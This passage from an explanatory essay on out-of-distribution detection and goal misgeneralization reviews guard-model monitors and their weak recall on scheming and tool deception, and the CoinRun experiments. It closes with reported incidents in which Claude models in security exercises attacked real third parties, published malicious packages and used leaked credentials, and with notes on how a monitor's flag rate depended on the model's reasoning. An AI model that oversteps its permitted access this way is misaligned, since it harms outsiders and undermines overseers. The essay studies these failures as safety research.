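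Developers therefore can't assume that an input is familiar just because a detector hasn't flagged it. But the 2016 paper wanted models to detect when they are performing badly, which is a different goal from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Flagging the ambiguous dog is a false alarm for an OOD detector, yet a doctor would want to check a diagnosis made with 55% confidence whether or not the scan was unusual. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two OOD scores to find a language model's wrong answers to commonsense questions. The better one reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The airplane is a problem for both goals because the classifier is confident and wrong.

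### When detection is possible at all

In the standard theoretical setup, a learner receives only examples from the training distribution and must later tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even when the two kinds don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the inputs in a gap could be of either kind.

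A learner can detect foreign inputs if they all lie more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. It accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. This rule lets no foreign input through, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. If the region's size has a known limit, so does the number of examples needed. Garov and Chaudhuri also give a method that works when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap but may lie arbitrarily close together, provided one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

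They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data has helpful properties of this kind. Developers can't confirm this from the training data, since the condition concerns inputs they haven't seen. A network can also destroy the separation, as one did when it gave cats and dogs the same features.

### Detectors as a second check

An imperfect detector may still catch errors that a classifier misses. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using guard models, classifiers that read a language model's conversations and flag unsafe behaviour. Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find misbehaviour that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They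 set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor caught.

The combined score added a weighted score from one or two detectors to the guard model's own score. The detectors were the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's features, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The table gives recall for a 9-billion-parameter guard model.

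| Misbehaviour | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
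| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven, all missing from the training data | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar misbehaviour, of the kind in the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding a detector helped more than enlarging the guard model. In another model family, the best combination of guard model and detector with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because the five models' outputs were nearly the same.

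The gains came mostly in categories where the guard model already caught some cases. No method in the study reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code. The guard model's features for many of the new conversations resembled its features for familiar ones, much as with the cats and dogs. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool hardly changes it.

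Detectors also flag harmless text that happens to be unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. For a service with 10,000 safe conversations a day, 500 in Swahili, false alarms would rise from 95 to almost 590. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left recall on misbehaviour unchanged, but reviewers would have to repeat this correction for each new kind of harmless text. Perplexity alone had a false alarm rate of 10.9% and an average recall of 43.1% over all eight kinds of misbehaviour, so it looks like the better choice if nobody can review the alarms.

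### Asking for help

The 2016 paper suggested that a system that has flagged an input could ask a human, act conservatively or gather more information. A robot in a noisy room, for example, could move closer to the speaker. The paper also pointed out that a decision may be too urgent to wait for a human's answer, and that it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when asking for help can keep an agent safe. In each round, their agent receives an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Some mistakes are irreparable, so the agent's score is its probability of getting through every round without making one. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

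In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into more regions than the agent has questions and picks the safe action in each region independently, so the agent has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the risks add up over many rounds.

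The agent can do much better under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that standard methods could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action that is safe for one input must be nearly as safe for similar inputs. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a policy that has mostly agreed with the mentor so far.
2. Occasionally ask the mentor at random, to improve this choice.
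3. Also ask whenever the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action that the policy now proposes.

The last step is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls to zero, and so does the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that have to earn rewards as well as stay safe, and whose actions affect which situations come next.

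The learner may need its mentor for a very long time. With T rounds and n features per input, the 2024 bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. Over a million rounds, this bound allows questions in 10% of rounds with one feature and 72% with ten. The model also assumes that the mentor answers every question immediately.

### The San Francisco blackout

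On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. The staff advise the cars but don't drive them, and Waymo says they respond to requests rather than monitoring the cars continuously.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the area and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64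 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Fire department records list three such instances. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another to make room for more crews at the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor finally phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

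Dark signals were familiar to these cars, but hundreds of cars meeting them within the same few hours was new. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises this to 30 a minute, 200 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. Waymo's actual capacity is unknown. It declined to give city supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Whether a car should request help therefore depends on how many others are doing so, and a detector that scores one input at a time can't take that into account.

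Stopping was not a safe fallback either. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked other Waymo cars. He suspects that the company had no good system for ranking requests for help when they exceeded its capacity. If the outage had also cut wireless communications, the cars would have received no help.

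Waymo said the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It responded with a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark signals "more decisively". This should mean fewer requests but also fewer human checks. Waymo later told the supervisors that it was also training hotline staff and sorting problems by priority. In November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

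### Algorithms and organizations

The blackout is a useful test of a broader criticism by Raji and Dobbe (2024). In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they compared the 2016 paper's categories with real failures and concluded that investigators hardly ever trace such failures to a technical malfunction. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Managers could have checked how drivers behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

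Much of the blackout fits this view. The cars requested help when in doubt, as the 2016 paper had proposed, but the company couldn't provide it in time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. There had been a warning in June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response. Still, the rule for when to ask for help was part of the cars' design, and the remedy included changing it.

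Raji and Dobbe examined safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight, but not distributional shift, which their cases arguably include. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. A new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer, and with them the right recommendation for some patients, but IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment kept making the same recommendations. Better management could have made the human drivers more attentive. But the Tesla gave no warning before it hit the truck, so even a fully staffed help desk would not have received a request for help.

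## When skill carries over but the goal does not

A speech recognizer that mistranscribes a noisy sentence lacks a skill that the new situation requires. An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which a system acts incompetently outside its training distribution, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Two experiments illustrate the difference with game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

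### The lava and the coin

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a lava world, where an agent must cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal square and loses 1 point for each step, with a limit of 100 steps. The bridge over the lava is always in the same place during training, but is one square higher or lower in the test.

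Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test layout, the Rainbow agents averaged −72.5 points and the A2C agents averaged −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. They seem to have learned a route instead of learning to look for the bridge.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studied agents in CoinRun, a video game where an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always against a wall at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored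 the coin and ran to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more random placement helped further. The agents learned to run well from thousands of different obstacle courses, but they learned to pursue the coin only when its position varied too.

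*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained in other ways. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to have desires or to represent a goal internally.

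One example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers prompted it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher could also handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The worked examples were equally consistent with the goal of asking only for missing values and the goal of always asking something before answering.

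### Confident and wrong about the goal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed that a system that couldn't perform well should at least detect that it was performing badly. This may not help against goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the agent may not have been uncertain about anything. Its network included a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that these predictions were highest at the end of the level and that a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. An agent that asks for help when it expects a low reward would therefore not have asked. An OOD detector might flag the moved coin, but only if it gave the coin's position more weight than the many harmless differences between levels.

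An agent can carry on even when it receives evidence that it is failing. Shah and colleagues describe one that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent only got stuck and lost few points.

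Greater skill can make the harm worse. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans ahead using two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. Predicting outcomes better usually reduces accidents, but if the reward model has learned to assign high reward to the right-hand wall instead of the coin, better predictions only help the agent reach the wall more reliably.

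This weakens an argument by Leike and colleagues for giving robustness a lower priority than badly specified rewards. They reasoned that any agent has an incentive to become more robust, because that would earn it more reward. In CoinRun, running right already earned the full reward during training, so the agent had no incentive to learn about the coin.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent keep every goal that fits its training data and ask a human when those goals call for different actions. "Go right" and "get the coin" would conflict as soon as the coin moved. However, an agent that acts only when all the goals call for the same action may be too cautious to be useful.

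### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

One objection is that behaviour can't prove which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. To test this, they made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times that it got there, so it wasn't trying to reach the wall and stay. But this leaves other explanations, including that the agent had no goal at all, only a habit of moving right.

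Sometimes even the intended goal is unclear. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fitted both finding lines and finding yellow things, so this choice was a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. It compares how probable an agent's path τ is under two mixtures:

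p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here R ranges over possible goals, d ranges over fixed rules for reacting to what is nearby, and η is the weight given to each in advance. If p_agent is larger and the true reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. The probability of goal-directedness was 99.99% for paths leading to the goal's old position and 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. But the result depends on the weights, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

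Poor performance can also hide a skill the model still has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately artificial setup, training a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Further training on A questions alone made the model answer almost always as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the zero on B doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to answer them.

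Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, partly answer the objection by testing whether agents' choices are consistent enough to predict. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts. The agents had never had to choose between two objects during training.

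They then gave each object a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B set to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If an agent chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then A scores about 2 higher than B, and B about 1 higher than C, so the agent should choose A over C about 95% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

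The preferences also reflected the agents' training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

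These results don't show that the network contains a goal, since an agent that merely detected crosses more easily could make equally consistent choices. But a prediction may be enough for a developer who wants to know what an agent will do in a new setting. So far the evidence comes from one network design, one learning algorithm and simple mazes, with a single training run per agent.

### Searching for the revealing cases

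Varied training is a natural remedy, but ordinary training can give too little weight to the few situations in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behavior. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it.

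Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose minimizing the worst regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score:

regret(π, θ) = maxπ′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected score, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and θ is the level. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The adversary would choose mazes with the cheese outside the corner, where the mouse's regret is 1 instead of 0.01.

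The researchers proved that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent's score will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The guarantee assumes that the agent can train on the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there.

In their experiments, standard training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of the three tasks and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had succeeded with 2% in CoinRun, so the necessary share depends on the task. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The best method also created similar levels by editing existing ones, and calculated each level's best achievable score exactly. It was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

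Developers usually can't calculate the best achievable score, so they estimate it, for example from the agent's best result so far. This failed in a task where mice collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earn points. Most training levels had plenty of chests, but the levels that could reveal a wrong goal had many keys and few chests. The agent rarely did well on those levels by chance, so its best result stayed low, the estimated regret was small and the adversary passed over them. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than standard training. The methods also can't use a kind of level that never appears, unless their edits can create it.

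### Claude outside the simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in a kind of situation that its safety tests had not covered. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

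Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the systems of unrelated third parties. In three of the incidents, the practice target had become unreachable or the model had failed to find the information it was looking for there.

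In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this interpretation in September, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the context, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

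Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it had just received. Just before it committed to publishing the package, signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted against outside systems stayed near 45%. In the combined results from two points in the transcript, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact in 17% of runs with signs of reality and 10% without, though the error bars overlapped. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

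Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even if this could cause harm. Reruns of the other models suggest that the balance between the two differed between incidents. The measures in the table vary slightly, so results are best compared within each model.

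| Model | What Anthropic added | Runs in which the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
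| Opus 4.7 | Record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

The research model mainly failed to recognize its situation. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped reliably only when it stated in its reasoning that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that its target might be real and continued anyway. A better detector of unfamiliar situations might have helped the research model, but it would have given Opus 4.7 no new information. Mythos 5 would also have needed the warning at the right moment. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder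 came just before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation could also mislead a safety check. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic doesn't call any of this goal misgeneralization, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The term could still apply if the intended goal was to solve the exercise without harming outsiders. A simulation contains no outsiders to harm, so training there may not distinguish this goal from solving the exercise by any means. But goal misgeneralization also requires correct rewards in training, so reward hacking would be a better description if faulty rewards taught the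 models to be reckless. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating explain much of why some models try to leave their test environments more than others do, but it found no single cause for the biased reasoning.

Training on cases where the right action is to stop seems to help, much as moving the coin did. Anthropic built deliberately impossible tasks in which a model earns reward only by accepting failure. It did not use early versions of them in the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

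Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so these rates don't show how often the models would cause it in ordinary use. In all of their harmful runs, the newer models had said, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.
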